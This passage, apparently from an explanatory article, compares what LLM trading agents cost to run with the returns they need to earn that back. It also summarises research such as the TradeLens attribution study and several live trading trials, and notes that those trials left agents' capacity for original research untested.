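In Barton and colleagues' comparison, the 416 decisions cost $8.25 with Qwen3.7 Plus and $203.61 with Claude Fable 5, or about 2 cents and 49 cents each. For an agent that trades crypto every hour of the year, that comes to:

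| Model | Yearly cost | Return needed on $10,000 |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.7 Plus | $174 | 1.7% |
| Claude Fable 5 | $4,288 | 43% |

If the two really decide equally well, the newcomer agent should use the cheaper one. It could also decide less often. At the weekly pace of rta-bench-1, even Claude Fable 5 would cost only about $25 a year.

*Can Agentic Trading Systems Pay for Their Own Intelligence?* (Duan, Li and colleagues, 2026) presents TradeLens, a tool that traces an agent's profits and costs back to its decisions. For example, suppose an agent makes $300 in a month when it would have made $250 by leaving its portfolio alone. Its decisions added $50, but if the model cost $80, the agent would have been $30 better off leaving the portfolio alone, even though the account shows a gain.

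Duan and colleagues found that DeepSeek-V3.2 chose poor assets, while GLM-4.7 bought and sold at bad times. Capital, trading frequency and system design mattered only because they increased or reduced the value of the agent's timing, so a larger account would not make a bad decision profitable.

### What the trials left untested

Most of these agents had to pick trades from what their prompts showed them, and an agent that does this will usually find the same opportunities as everyone else. On Hyperliquid, the prompt listed nine of about a hundred contracts, all of which had moved sharply or traded heavily, and almost half of the agents' trades were in those nine. Agents bought the third-biggest gainer, which was on the list, about 1.75 times as often as the fourth-biggest, which was not.

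Few of the agents could do original research. Wang's agents made one model call per decision and had no tools. In *Prediction Arena*, the models could search the web, take notes and trade, but they had no access to files or a command line, so they could not write and run programs. They could search all of Polymarket for neglected contracts, but only for a month and only within a series of quick decisions.

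Access to tools and a memory is not enough to make an agent a patient researcher. *LiveMACE* gave some of its agents a large set of tools and others a memory that lasted all 30 days. GPT-5.4 searched its memory 332 times but saved only one lesson in it. Compared with the same models without a memory, returns ranged from 6.5 percentage points lower for Qwen3-Max to 2.9 points higher for Grok-4.20.

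Azhang thinks a language model needs "a very sophisticated harness" and a good data platform to have any chance of making money. His company sells a system for building trading agents, so he has an interest in that view, but some evidence supports it. The agents in these trials were much better at carrying out rules than at choosing trades. When Wang told GPT-5.6 Luna to keep at least 30% of its money in cash in uncertain markets, it cut its shareholdings in all six comparisons. A model that follows rules this well could probably carry out a good strategy if it had one.

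An agent might look for one by spending a month collecting prices from an obscure market, writing a program to find patterns and testing the best of them with very small trades. The trials so far provide hardly any evidence about that approach, because they mostly covered large companies' shares, major currencies and popular cryptocurrencies, where competition is strongest, and most of the live trials used models from the spring of 2026 or earlier. In May 2026, Nof1 was preparing a second season of Alpha Arena, in which models would be able to search the web, think for longer and take several steps before each trade.
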